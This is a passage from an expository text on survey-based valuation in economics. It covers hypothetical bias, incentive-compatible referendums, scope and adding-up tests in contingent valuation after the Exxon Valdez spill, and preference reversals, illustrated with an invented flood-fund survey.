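| *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* | 115 effects from 77 studies | 1.21 | Larger for costly and specialty products |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | 1.79 for sums, 2.37 for percentages | Confidence intervals 1.56 to 2.04 and 1.93 to 2.80, with large differences between studies |
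| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 | Outliers common in such data |

No single ratio would correct every survey, because the ratio seems to depend on the amount of money involved. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated value of $10 implied a ratio of about 1, while $21.50 implied 1.5 and $32.50 implied 2. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, since a study whose stated average is too high by chance will show both a large stated value and a large ratio. But *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* also reports more bias for expensive products.

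The kind of good matters too, though less consistently. In one pair of experiments, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter found significant bias when people chose contributions to a wildlife campaign, but none when they chose a voucher for themselves. They suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and that a survey lets them do so without giving any money. Answers about the flood fund could be biased in the same way.

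Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) describe both experiments in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review of 57 articles. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, often including cost, and researchers infer what each feature is worth to them. Many of the studies found bias in the total that people would pay, or in how many would buy anything, but not in the rate at which people traded one feature for another. A study of beach visitors, for instance, produced biased forecasts of how many trips people would make but reliable estimates of how they valued access. This pattern matches the bottom-left result in the invented flood survey, where residents overstated both sums by the same factor.

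Stated values can even be lower than those inferred from market behaviour. *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation* (Zawojska and Czajkowski, 2015) reports that a 1996 meta-analysis by Richard Carson and colleagues included 616 comparisons between stated values and values inferred from behaviour, such as travel costs. On average, the stated values were 0.89 times the inferred ones. The two kinds of study often covered different people and slightly different goods, but the result is still evidence against the idea that surveys inflate values by a fixed amount.

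### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Even a ratio of exactly 1 does not show that individuals did what they said. If 50 of 100 residents say they will give to the flood fund and 50 give, the ratio is 1, though it may be that only 25 residents did both.

| | Gave | Did not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Said yes** | 25 | 25 |
| **Said no** | 25 | 25 |

The treasurer forecasts the total correctly, but half of the residents who said yes gave, and so did half of those who said no, so knowing a resident's answer would not help a volunteer predict whether she would give. If 45 residents had both said yes and given, the total number of donors would still be 50, but 90% of those who said yes would have given, against 10% of those who said no. Individual answers can also be informative when the total is wrong. If everyone gives half of what they state, the ratio of stated to actual donations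 is 2, but the answers still rank the residents correctly from least to most generous.

When the same people answer the survey and face the real choice, they may try to live up to their answers. A meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues found less bias when the same people answered and paid, but one by Schmidt and Bijmolt found more.

Health research offers some of the better evidence on individuals. In 2018 Matthew Quaife and colleagues reviewed choice experiments that predicted health choices, and pooled the data from six of them. The experiments correctly identified 88% of the people who went on to take up an option, but only 34% of those who did not. If 50 people in 100 take up a vaccine, such a model would predict that 77 will, and would be wrong about 33 of them. It would be right about 61 of the 100 people, compared with 50 if it predicted that everyone would take the vaccine. Quaife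 and colleagues called the predictions reasonable, which seems generous for individuals. Haghani and colleagues report that health studies often find negligible bias, but the results depend heavily on whether a study compares trade-offs, totals or particular people.

In the vaccine example, predicted refusals are more reliable than predicted acceptances. Of the 23 people predicted to refuse, 17 do (74%), while only 44 of the 77 predicted to accept take the vaccine (57%). Paschal Sheeran found a similar asymmetry in a 2002 review of intentions and health behaviour. In the median study, 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of people who did not intend to act did so anyway. People can miss a screening appointment for many reasons, but they rarely attend one without intending to.

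### When the truth is the best answer

Economists explain much of this variation by respondents' incentives rather than by weakness of will or self-image. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, treat a survey answer as an act like any other. Governments and firms use surveys to make decisions, so a respondent who cares about a decision should give whichever answer helps her most, which may not be the truthful one.

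Suppose the city asks residents to vote yes or no on a compulsory charge of $30 per household for the flood fund. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw from Carson and Groves four conditions that together make truthful voting a resident's best strategy:

- She cares about the outcome.
- The city can make people pay.
- The question asks for a yes or a no on a single project.
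- The project never becomes less likely as more people vote yes, and a yes sometimes makes it more likely.

The proof is short. Let $U_1$ be how well off the resident is if the fund goes ahead and she pays $30, and $U_0$ how well off she is if it does not. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ be the chances that it goes ahead after she votes yes or no. By voting yes instead of no, she changes her expected utility by

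$$(p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}})(U_1 - U_0)$$

The first bracket is never negative. If she prefers the fund with the charge, the second bracket is positive, so voting yes can only help her. If she prefers to keep her $30, it is negative, so voting yes can only hurt her. She therefore does best to vote truthfully, whatever her neighbours do, as long as the city gives the survey any weight.

If her vote cannot change anything, the first bracket is zero and every answer serves her equally well. She may still tell the truth, but she has no economic reason to. Carson and Groves call such a question inconsequential, and standard economic theory does not predict how people will answer it. A later chapter, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2011), applies this argument to laboratory tests of hypothetical bias. In their view, an experiment in which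 researchers tell people their answers will have no effect is "completely useless" as evidence about surveys that governments use.

Other kinds of questions give people reasons to misreport, often in a predictable direction. If the fund relies on donations, a resident who says she will give makes the appeal more likely and can still decide later not to give. A shopper can say yes to a new product to help bring it to market. Someone asked about a product already on sale may state a low value, hoping to keep the price down. With three options, a respondent whose favourite has little chance of winning may support her second choice to keep out the third, as voters do in elections.

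Donations also complicate the ratio $H$. Residents who say they will give have a reason to overstate the amount, but when the collector arrives they have a reason to give less than the fund is worth to them and let others pay for it. Carson and Groves therefore object to treating the gap between the two figures as the survey's error, since the true value may lie between them. Their objection holds if the city wants to know what the fund is worth to residents. A treasurer who only wants to know how much the appeal will raise can still treat the whole gap as error.

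Zawojska and Czajkowski re-examine the tests of stated values in this light and conclude that studies meeting the conditions consistently support the method. Polls taken shortly before elections and referendums, which Carson and Groves also cite, predict the results well. But only a few valuation studies meet the conditions. For private goods, the theory can explain stated values that are too high or too low, and Zawojska and Czajkowski suggest that where stated and actual values agree, opposite incentives may have cancelled out. Because the theory can fit all three results, each gives it little support.

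Experiments that vary the chance that a vote counts are a harder test, and their results are mixed. In one by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor, participants voted in referendums that had a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being binding. They voted as people did in a fully binding referendum only when the chance exceeded 50%. Carson, Groves and List found no significant difference in votes between chances of 20%, 50% and 80%. On a strict reading of the theory, any chance above zero should be enough to make people vote as if the referendum were binding, so the result at 25% is hard to reconcile with it. People may ignore small chances, or may not think hard about a vote that probably won't count.

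Nobody can check whether a stated value is correct, so some experimenters assign the value themselves. For example, they promise a participant $8 if a project passes, then check whether she votes for it at a cost of $5. In most of these experiments people voted in line with their assigned values, but Yohei Mitani and Nicholas Flores found that people departed from them more often as the chance that the vote would be binding fell from 25% to 10% and 1%. This is good evidence that people will report a value truthfully when they know it, but not that they have a definite value for a flood fund or a wetland, because the experimenter has removed the need to work one out.

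### Tree rows in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in the field in 2009, with 220 volunteers in Quebec City. Each volunteer voted yes or no on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, either along a stream or as a windbreak beside a road. The projects varied in length, in the number of rows and in cost, which ranged from C$10 to C$75 per person. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

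- In the first real-payment group, a die picked one of the 12 projects. Its chance of going ahead equalled the share of people who had voted for it, and if it went ahead, everyone paid.
- In the second, each vote put a poker chip in a bag, coloured for a project or black for no project, and a single draw decided the outcome.
- In the third, people knew that their votes could lead to a real project and a real payment, but not how.
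- In the stated-preference group, nobody paid and the votes could not directly plant any trees.

The researchers told all four groups that policymakers would see the results.

The three real-payment groups showed no statistically detectable difference in how they valued the projects, so the exact rule seems to have made little difference to average values. The stated-preference group gave higher values. For a windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, its average was C$59.63, compared with C$45.05 in the first real-payment group, a ratio of 1.32. It also overvalued individual features, at about 6 cents for each extra metre of trees compared with 4 cents. This is an exception to the pattern in which people overstate totals but not trade-offs.

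After the vote, the researchers asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the stated-preference group, 25 of the 55 people expected their choices to have at most a weak influence. Without those 25, the group's values no longer differed significantly from those of any real-payment group.

Vossler and colleagues conclude that whether people think a survey matters is far more important than whether the payment is real or hypothetical. The experiment supports this less firmly than their wording suggests. With only 30 people left, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also measured belief in influence instead of assigning it at random, so the 30 may have differed from the 25 in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the cost. Vossler and colleagues add that the result may not carry over to a hotly disputed subject,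 where respondents have more reason to vote strategically.

### A survey checked against secret ballots

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) found a close match between survey answers about invented immigrants and real votes on citizenship applications. From 1970 to 2003, many Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on which immigrants could become citizens, according to MIT News. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to succeed than otherwise similar applicants. The study compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected support in the surveys and in the referendums.

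Hainmueller and colleagues tried several survey designs. In a vignette, respondents read a short description of a person, while in a conjoint survey they see the person's characteristics in a list. The most accurate design was a conjoint survey that showed two immigrants side by side. Its estimates came within 2 percentage points, on average, of the effects in the referendums.

Respondents expressed prejudice to a researcher as well as in a secret ballot, perhaps because each pair of immigrants differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference had decided a given answer. The survey also matched the referendums unusually closely in action and target, since both asked citizens to accept or reject a described applicant. Consequentiality cannot explain the survey's accuracy, because no real applicant's citizenship depended on the answers. So people can answer truthfully without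 an economic reason to do so, at least when they have nothing to gain by lying.

The test concerns the effects of characteristics on a whole electorate. It does not show that the surveys could predict the number of rejections or how any particular citizen voted.

### Changing what people intend

A stated intention can match a later act without causing it. A person who has run every morning for years will say she intends to run next week and then do so, but her habit may explain both. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this problem by looking only at experiments that had changed people's intentions and testing whether behaviour changed as well.

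Across 47 tests, the average treatment raised people's intentions to do something by 0.66 standard deviations but moved their behaviour in the same direction by only 0.36. Even 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment that persuades people to exercise may also change their behaviour by teaching them how. Intentions had less effect on behaviour when people had less control over it, or when they did it often enough, in stable surroundings, to form habits.

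Studies of hypothetical bias tend to miss the practical obstacles to acting on a stated value, because a participant who values a tree project, for example, can pay at once with cash from the researcher. Outside such a study, a resident who sincerely means to give to a flood fund may lose the leaflet or find her account empty at the end of the month. Her failure to give would lower the correlation between answers and actions, but it would not show that she misreported how much the fund mattered to her.

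### Warnings, certainty and oaths

Economists have developed several repairs for hypothetical bias. Loomis (2014) divides them into changes to the survey itself and adjustments to the answers afterwards.

The best-known change to the survey is a warning before the question, which economists call "cheap talk". The researcher explains that people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay, and asks respondents to answer as if they really had to pay. In 1999 Cummings and Taylor reported that a long warning made hypothetical votes similar to real ones. Others have had less success. In List's auctions of sports cards, a warning worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers.

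Carson and Groves doubt that such warnings make people more truthful. A respondent who learns that other people said yes and then did not pay may conclude that the project is poor, or that it will collapse because others will not pay their share. Either belief would give her a reason to say no unrelated to honesty. Researchers expect stated values to be too high, so they are liable to count any fall as a success. Carson and Groves are more favourable to a milder version that only reminds people to consider whether they can afford the payment.

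In a certainty adjustment, the researcher asks people who said yes how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and counts the less certain answers as no. Patricia Champ and colleagues used this method in a 1997 study of donations to remove old roads near the Grand Canyon. When they counted only people who gave the maximum of 10, the stated donations were close to the actual ones. Loomis concludes that analysts can use such scales to reduce stated amounts to the level of actual cash contributions.

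The cut-off score is hard to choose. If 60 of 100 people say yes and 30 later pay, there will usually be some score that about 30 of the 60 reach. A researcher who has the payments can find that score, but one who has only the survey must take a cut-off from another study. Champ and Richard Bishop later found that a cut-off of 8 worked best for donations to wind power. Because the method can only change yes answers to no, it will also introduce a bias where there was none.

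An oath does not have this limitation. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues (2013) asked participants to swear on their honour to tell the truth, then held auctions in which they bid to protect dolphins. Compared with ordinary hypothetical auctions, the oath reduced very high bids and led some people who would have bid nothing to bid a positive sum. If the oath had only made people more cautious, it would not have raised any bids. But an oath can only help people report what they know. A resident who has to construct her value for the flood fund on the spot can swear to it sincerely and still act differently in March.

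Reviewers differ on how well corrections for hypothetical bias work. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, drew on 131 studies and found that warnings, certainty questions and consequentiality all significantly reduced the bias. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues found the corrections effective overall, with some variation, and recommended that every choice experiment use at least one. Atozou and colleagues, however, saw no consensus on how effective the corrections are.

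Most of the evidence behind these conclusions comes from experiments with rather artificial payments. Haghani and colleagues count 39 choice-experiment studies that compared hypothetical choices with choices that had some consequences within an experiment, but only seven that compared them with everyday choices people made without knowing anyone was observing them. A correction that makes survey answers match laboratory payments may not make them match what people give at their own front doors.

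### When to rely on a stated value

Stated values predict behaviour best when the question describes a specific choice people will soon face and the researcher wants to forecast what a group will do. It also helps if people can easily carry out what they say and have nothing to gain by misreporting it. A poll on the eve of a referendum meets all of these conditions, while a survey asking whether people would support a future conservation charity meets almost none.

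Researchers can usually rely more on the relative importance of features than on the total sum, although the Quebec volunteers overstated both. They should be more cautious when predicting what individuals will do, particularly those who say yes. When people lack money, time or opportunity, their failure to act is weak evidence about their values. There is also the question of whether conduct is a sound standard for judging stated values at all.

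Convincing respondents that their answers count is good practice for a vote on a compulsory charge, but it could inflate the answers to a survey about donations. A resident who thinks a high answer will help launch the flood appeal has more reason to exaggerate than one who thinks nobody will read it. The city could learn what the fund is worth to residents by asking them to vote on a charge that it might really impose. To forecast an appeal, it would do better to ask residents about the same request they will hear at the door, and to check their answers against a small real collection before the treasurer commits any money.

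## Whether stated values respond to what should matter

The city could check the coherence of its flood survey before anyone gave any money. Researchers have argued most about whether stated values respond to one relevant difference, the amount of the good. If residents say they would pay no more to repair 1,000 homes than to repair 100, it is unclear what their answers measure.

Economists call the size of what is on offer its scope. The argument over scope grew heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, because a lot of money then depended on it. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) recounts that the state of Alaska paid for a survey that put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion. Another estimate put the direct losses from missed recreation at $4 million. The larger figure included what the coast was worth to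 people who might never go there, which only a survey could estimate.

### The scope test and the adding-up test

A survey passes a scope test if people would pay more for a larger amount of a good than for a smaller one:

$$\text{WTP}(\text{more}) > \text{WTP}(\text{less})$$

Residents pass the test if they state $20 for 100 homes and $35 for 1,000, but fail if they state $20 for both. The inequality only requires a higher amount for 1,000 homes, so $20.50 would also pass if the sample were large enough to rule out chance.

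The adding-up test is stricter. Suppose that programme A repairs 100 homes on the north bank and programme B repairs 100 on the south bank. Then

$$\text{WTP}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{WTP}(A) + \text{WTP}(B, \text{ given } A)$$

This follows from the definition of willingness to pay. Let $y$ be a resident's income and $a$ the most she would pay for A. With A and an income of $y-a$, she is exactly as well off as she was at the start. Let $b$ be the most she would then pay for B. With both programmes and $y-a-b$, she is again as well off as at the start, so $a+b$ is the most she would pay for both. The equation holds however quickly she loses interest in further repairs, but only if she values B as though she already has A and has paid for it.

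In the invented results below, separate random groups of residents answer each question, and sampling error is negligible.

| For A | For B, given A | For A and B | Scope test | Adding-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12 | $32 | Passes | Passes |
| $20 | $2 | $22 | Passes | Passes |
| $20 | $18 | $22 | Passes | Fails |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | Fails | Fails |

A scope test alone cannot distinguish the cities in the two middle rows, because residents of both would pay only $2 more for two programmes than for one. When asked what they would pay to add B with A already in place, residents in the second row confirm that they care little about a second round of repairs. Those in the third row say $18, although their other answers value the same repairs at $2.

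Researchers can run either test between groups, as here, or within one person. Economists call a scope test external if it compares groups and internal if it compares one person's answers. Another paper with the main title *Contingent Valuation*, by Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), reports that surveys have almost always passed internal tests. Critics are unimpressed, because a resident who has just said $20 for 100 homes can see that she should say more for 1,000. Most of the dispute is therefore about external tests.

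### Three numbers of birds

Exxon expected the government to use a contingent valuation survey against it, and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to study the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people in two shopping malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of North America. Waterfowl die when they land on the ponds, and the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, depending on the questionnaire.

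| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers used | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 | 0.04 cents |

Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, but none of the differences between the three sets of answers was statistically significant. A companion survey, which compared preventing small oil spills with preventing all oil spills, gave similar results but attracted almost no attention.

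The mean values for the programmes could still differ, even though the study found no significant difference. The answers varied widely, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about $15 for the $8 gap between the smallest and largest programmes. The data therefore fit anything from $21 less for the extra 198,000 birds to $37 more. Desvousges and colleagues estimated that they would have needed samples at least twice as large for differences of the size they observed to be significant. One of their two statistical models gave means of about $80, $80 and $123, a difference of borderline significance, but the other model fitted the answers better.

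For judging size, a more useful figure is the scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which payments rise when the amount rises by 1%:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(W_2/W_1)}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two amounts and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the mean payments for them. The elasticity is 1 if payments rise in proportion to the amount and 0 if they don't change with it. For 2,000 and 200,000 birds it is about 0.02. Even if the mean payment had risen by $37, the elasticity would be only 0.08. So the bird study shows that people responded very little to a hundredfold increase, though it cannot show that they ignored the number entirely.

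Defenders of contingent valuation blame this particular survey. Carson and colleagues describe it as a short questionnaire that people filled in alone in a mall. Nearly a third of the answers were unusable, many because they contained no number. Carson notes that the questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". He thinks many professional ecologists would have responded just as weakly to those figures. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people said they would pay considerably more for the larger share.

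Hanemann's result is good evidence that people attend to shares, but it does less to excuse the original answers. If 200,000 birds are about 2% of the population, then 2,000 are about 0.02%, so the shares also differ by a factor of a hundred. The verbal labels hid this difference. A respondent could reasonably have read all three labels as "hardly any", but her answer would then reflect the wording rather than the value she places on the birds.

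### A part worth as much as the whole

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, varied scope by nesting one good inside another. They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. The average amounts were about the same. But people who had just valued the whole package named much smaller sums for the equipment and personnel than people who were asked only about that part.

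Both results are called "embedding", which has caused some confusion. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* avoids the word because researchers have used it for several phenomena, only some of which violate economic theory. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, likewise finds two different embedding effects in Kahneman and Knetsch's data.

The fall in value after people have considered the larger package need not be an error. Carson and colleagues give a stylised example in which some Chicago residents would pay $100 for cleaner air at home and then $30 more for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. Others, who hear about the canyon first, would pay $60 for it and then $70 for Chicago. The canyon is worth $60 or $30 depending on whether it comes first or second, but both groups would pay $130 in total, so their answers are consistent. People offer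 less for the second improvement because they have less money left after the first and because one improvement partly substitutes for the other. Adding the two first offers would wrongly value the package at $160.

Critics reply that these effects should be small for such different goods, and that some of the observed drops are very large. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports a study by Kemp and Maxwell in which people who reached a good through a series of increasingly narrow questions valued it at 1/300 of what people asked only about that good would pay.

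Carson and colleagues answer that intuitions from shopping are misleading here, because people choose how much they buy but not how much clean air they get. They use the economist Angus Deaton's estimates for British consumers, in which a 1% rise in the price of clothing raises demand for food by only 0.08%, and a 1% rise in the price of food raises demand for clothing by 0.21%. When somebody else fixes the quantities, the relevant elasticities come from inverting the full matrix of price elasticities, and they are far larger. An extra 1% of clothing then lowers what people would pay for a little more food by about 2.6%, and an extra 1% of food lowers what they would pay for clothing by about 7%. The calculation shows that steep falls can fit standard theory, but not that a fall to 1/300 is right for any particular good.

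The adding-up test avoids much of this argument because it asks people to value the second good with the first already in place. Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard ran such a test in 1993 on wilderness areas that timber companies might log. Baron reports that people would pay little or no more to protect three areas than others would pay to protect one. That alone could mean that one protected wilderness is enough. But other groups, told that one or two areas were already protected, would pay just as much to protect the next. If each group would pay $30 for a single area, for example, protecting all three should be worth $90, but people asked about all three would pay only about $30.

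This result is harder to explain away than the bird study, so Carson mostly criticizes the test. It requires people valuing the second good to imagine that they already have the first and have paid for it, which is a lot to ask in a survey. But Ian Bateman and colleagues found that students also failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, so the failure is not limited to surveys or unfamiliar goods. Like Knetsch and Sinden's result with lottery tickets, this defends the use of surveys only for predicting what people will do.

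The result of a scope test can also depend on the statistical method. In another part of their study, Diamond and his co-authors reported no significant difference between payments for three wilderness areas of different sizes ($p = 0.42$). Carson and colleagues report that a reanalysis of the same answers, which related payment to acreage, found a significant effect ($p = 0.01$).

### Attitudes in dollars

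Diamond and Hausman conclude from such failures that the answers do not measure economic value at all. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argue that the answers express attitudes rather than prices. When asked about oiled birds, respondents have a feeling of some strength and name a sum of money that seems about as strong, with little regard for the number of birds.

If that is right, people should answer similarly on any scale. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people brief "headlines" about threats to the environment or public health, each with a sentence describing a remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others rated their support for the remedy or how satisfying contributing would be. Baron notes that the ratings of importance and support were also insensitive to quantity, and that in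 related work by Kahneman and others, stated payments closely followed ratings of importance and satisfaction.

People's answers may barely respond to the sum of money they are given as a standard. In 1979 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to express the seriousness of different kinds of death as a ratio to a standard sum, which was $10,000 for some and $1,000,000 for others. Both groups gave the same ratios. Taken literally, these answers mean that the $1,000,000 group considered each death a hundred times as serious as the other group did.

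Baron and Greene found something similar with safety devices for drivers. People would pay about the same for a device whether it prevented one death per million drivers or ten. When asked what they would pay *for each* death prevented, they again gave about the same figure in both cases. Someone who answers $20 every time has valued the device that prevents ten deaths at $20 in one version of the question and $200 in the other, so it is difficult to treat either answer as the price they put on it.

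Psychologists disagree about what the attitude is. Kahneman and Knetsch thought people were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing. Carson and colleagues see no problem with this, since economic theory counts whatever makes people better off, regardless of motive. That is a fair defence of the motive, but if a resident is buying the feeling, her $20 measures how much she values that feeling rather than the repairs.

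Baron doubts that satisfaction is the main cause. People ignore quantity when they rate importance, even though rating involves no contribution. They also nearly ignore it when paying for their own safety. In one study of car safety devices, people would pay only 20% more for three times the reduction in risk. He suggests instead that people report how important they feel a *type* of good is, regardless of how much of it is on offer. Most of his evidence fits this, though only modest attention to quantity would be needed to produce the 20% increase.

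How people expect to pay may also affect the values they state. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports that a psychological model of altruism could account for people's stated payments for environmental quality, except when the payments were taxes. That gives some reason to expect people's answers to resemble donations less when the charge is compulsory.

### Good reasons for a weak response

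Sometimes people are right to pay little more for a larger amount of something. Each extra unit may be worth less to them, so someone who mainly wants a few wild places to survive may care a great deal about the first and hardly at all about the tenth. A large increase can even be unwelcome. Carson mentions that people may welcome a modest increase in the wolf population but object to a large one.

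Budgets are another reason, since a resident who sets aside $25 a month for good causes cannot offer ten times her $20 for ten times as many homes. Baron and Greene tested this explanation by asking how much people would accept to give something up, because a small budget doesn't limit what a person can receive. If the second of two goods adds little once people have the first, people should ask for more than twice as much to give up both as to give up one. Instead, they asked for less than twice as much. Budgets and diminishing value surely limit some answers, but they cannot easily explain that result or the $20 and $200 above.

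Respondents may also doubt that the larger programme would work. Suppose that a resident would pay $20 if 100 repairs were certain and $35 if 1,000 were, but she would lose her money if the city failed to deliver. If she gives the small scheme a 90% chance and the large one a 50% chance, they are worth roughly

$$0.9 \times \$20 = \$18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times \$35 = \$17.50$$

to her. She fails the scope test although she cares a good deal about the number of homes. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents how likely they think each scheme is to succeed, which is cheap and worth doing in any scope test.

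With small risks, though, people often fail to grasp the amount in the first place. Carson and colleagues describe a study by Corso, Hammitt and Graham in which the amount people said they would pay hardly changed with the size of a risk reduction when they read about it in words. With one of the visual aids they tested, it rose almost in proportion to the reduction.

### Making the amount hard to ignore

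The risk study suggests that sensitivity depends partly on how the survey represents the good. In 1993 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues compared two ways of asking about river clean-ups. As Baron describes it, people's choices between two programmes varied significantly with how much each would clean up, but the sums people named themselves did not. The researchers did not test whether the two methods differed, and a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other is only weak evidence that they do.

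The improvement, if it is real, probably comes from seeing two amounts together rather than from choosing itself. In a large survey by Daniel McFadden, people who named a sum would pay 57% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. Those who only accepted or refused a stated price would pay 34% more, and they valued one area more than three.

Other changes that draw attention to quantity have had some success. Baron and Greene asked people about cuts to government programmes, and the amount people would pay to prevent a cut varied more with its size when they had to specify the size themselves. They also asked about insurance for transplants and for costly cancer treatment. People who first saw the full list of what insurance could cover valued the two at $163 together and $165 separately. People who didn't see the list valued them at $155 together and $180 separately.

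Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the bird study, came to think that external scope tests are more demanding than market choices. In his foreword to the 2010 edition by Desvousges and colleagues, he points out that shoppers see the alternatives side by side, whereas each person in the mall saw a single number of birds. This is a good reason to show respondents several amounts, but doing so brings back the weakness of internal tests, because people who see the amounts together may be working out what a consistent person would say.

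### What the 1993 panel required

After the Exxon Valdez settlement, the US Department of Commerce convened a panel for its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel reported in 1993 that well-conducted surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended that any survey for use in litigation pass an external scope test, in which separate samples value a smaller and a larger version of the good. The bird study was one of the few studies the panel mentioned.

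By the defenders' count, most surveys meet this standard. Carson and colleagues cite a 1997 review by Carson in which 31 studies found a significant response to scope between groups and four did not. (In 2012, Carson cited the same review but gave the first figure as 30.) The strongest cases are two large face-to-face surveys, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and the other about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia. In both, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good. These results show that surveys can sometimes detect scope.

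Scope tests do not settle how large a response should be. The panel listed an inadequate response to scope among several faults, any one of which would lead it to call a survey's findings "unreliable". Counting statistically significant differences does not show that responses are adequate, because a large enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. McFadden's 57% more for 57 areas corresponds to a scope elasticity of 0.11, and the 20% more for three times the road safety to 0.17. Nobody has established whether such figures are too low, since that depends on how fast the value of each additional unit really falls, which the survey was supposed to find out.

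Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued this point in 2012, and *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) disputed it. Desvousges and his co-authors had meanwhile run their own adding-up test. The answers failed it, and another economist then questioned the quality of the data. The participants had interests of their own, since Exxon paid for the bird study and Carson led the economic side of the government's case over the same spill.

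Reviewers still disagree sharply about contingent valuation. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls the method "hopeless" and lists embedding among three long-standing problems. He would give such surveys "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve these problems. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, accuse him of reading the literature selectively and regard the debate as open. They think that surveys tend to pass scope tests, and see little support for treating the adding-up test as decisive.

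Carson and colleagues call external scope tests a poor investment when the tests take money from designing the survey and enlarging the sample. That may be sound advice for an agency that wants the value of one fixed project. But a council choosing between 100 homes and 1,000 needs to know what the difference is worth, so it should pay for the second sample that an external test requires.

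## What else changes the answer

Invariance tests are easier to interpret than scope tests in one respect, because the expected change in the answers is zero and doesn't have to be worked out. A resident who would give $20 to the flood fund should say so whether the question about the park comes first or last.

### Four conditions

Slovic names two conditions, description invariance and procedure invariance, and research on surveys and shopping adds two more. In the definitions below, $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers A to B.

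- Description invariance: if two descriptions refer to the same options, the person ranks the options the same way under both.
- Procedure invariance: equivalent methods of asking produce the same ranking. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sums a person considers exactly as good as A and B, then $A \succ B$ in a direct choice whenever $C_A > C_B$.
- Order invariance: the answer does not depend on where the question comes in the survey, or on where an option comes in the list.
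- Independence from irrelevant options: whether a person prefers A to B does not depend on whether C is also available.

Researchers usually test a weaker version of the last condition on groups. If $P$ is the share of people who choose A, then

$$P(A \mid A, B, C \text{ on offer}) \le P(A \mid A, B \text{ on offer})$$

A third option can take support away from A, but it should never add to it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

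Preference reversal is the best-studied failure of procedure invariance, and Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein predicted it before they observed it. In 1968 they had found, as described earlier, that chances counted for more in choices and money for more in prices. People's prices followed the amount they could win when they liked a bet and the amount they could lose when they disliked it. So with a suitable pair of bets, the same person should choose one and put a higher price on the other.

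They tested the prediction in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students gave the riskier bet a higher price every single time they had chosen the safer one. Two years later they published a replication from the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where each chip was worth 25 cents. One pair of bets looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
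| **Safer bet** | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| **Long shot** | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The safer one pays $\frac{11}{12} \times 12 - \frac{1}{12} \times 24 = 9$, and the long shot pays $\frac{2}{12} \times 79 - \frac{10}{12} \times 5 = 9$. Each player first chose between them and later stated the lowest price at which he would sell each one.

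About half the players chose each bet, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Knowing which bet a player chose was therefore almost no help in predicting which he would price higher. The players who reversed were not merely careless, since only roughly one in ten of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet.

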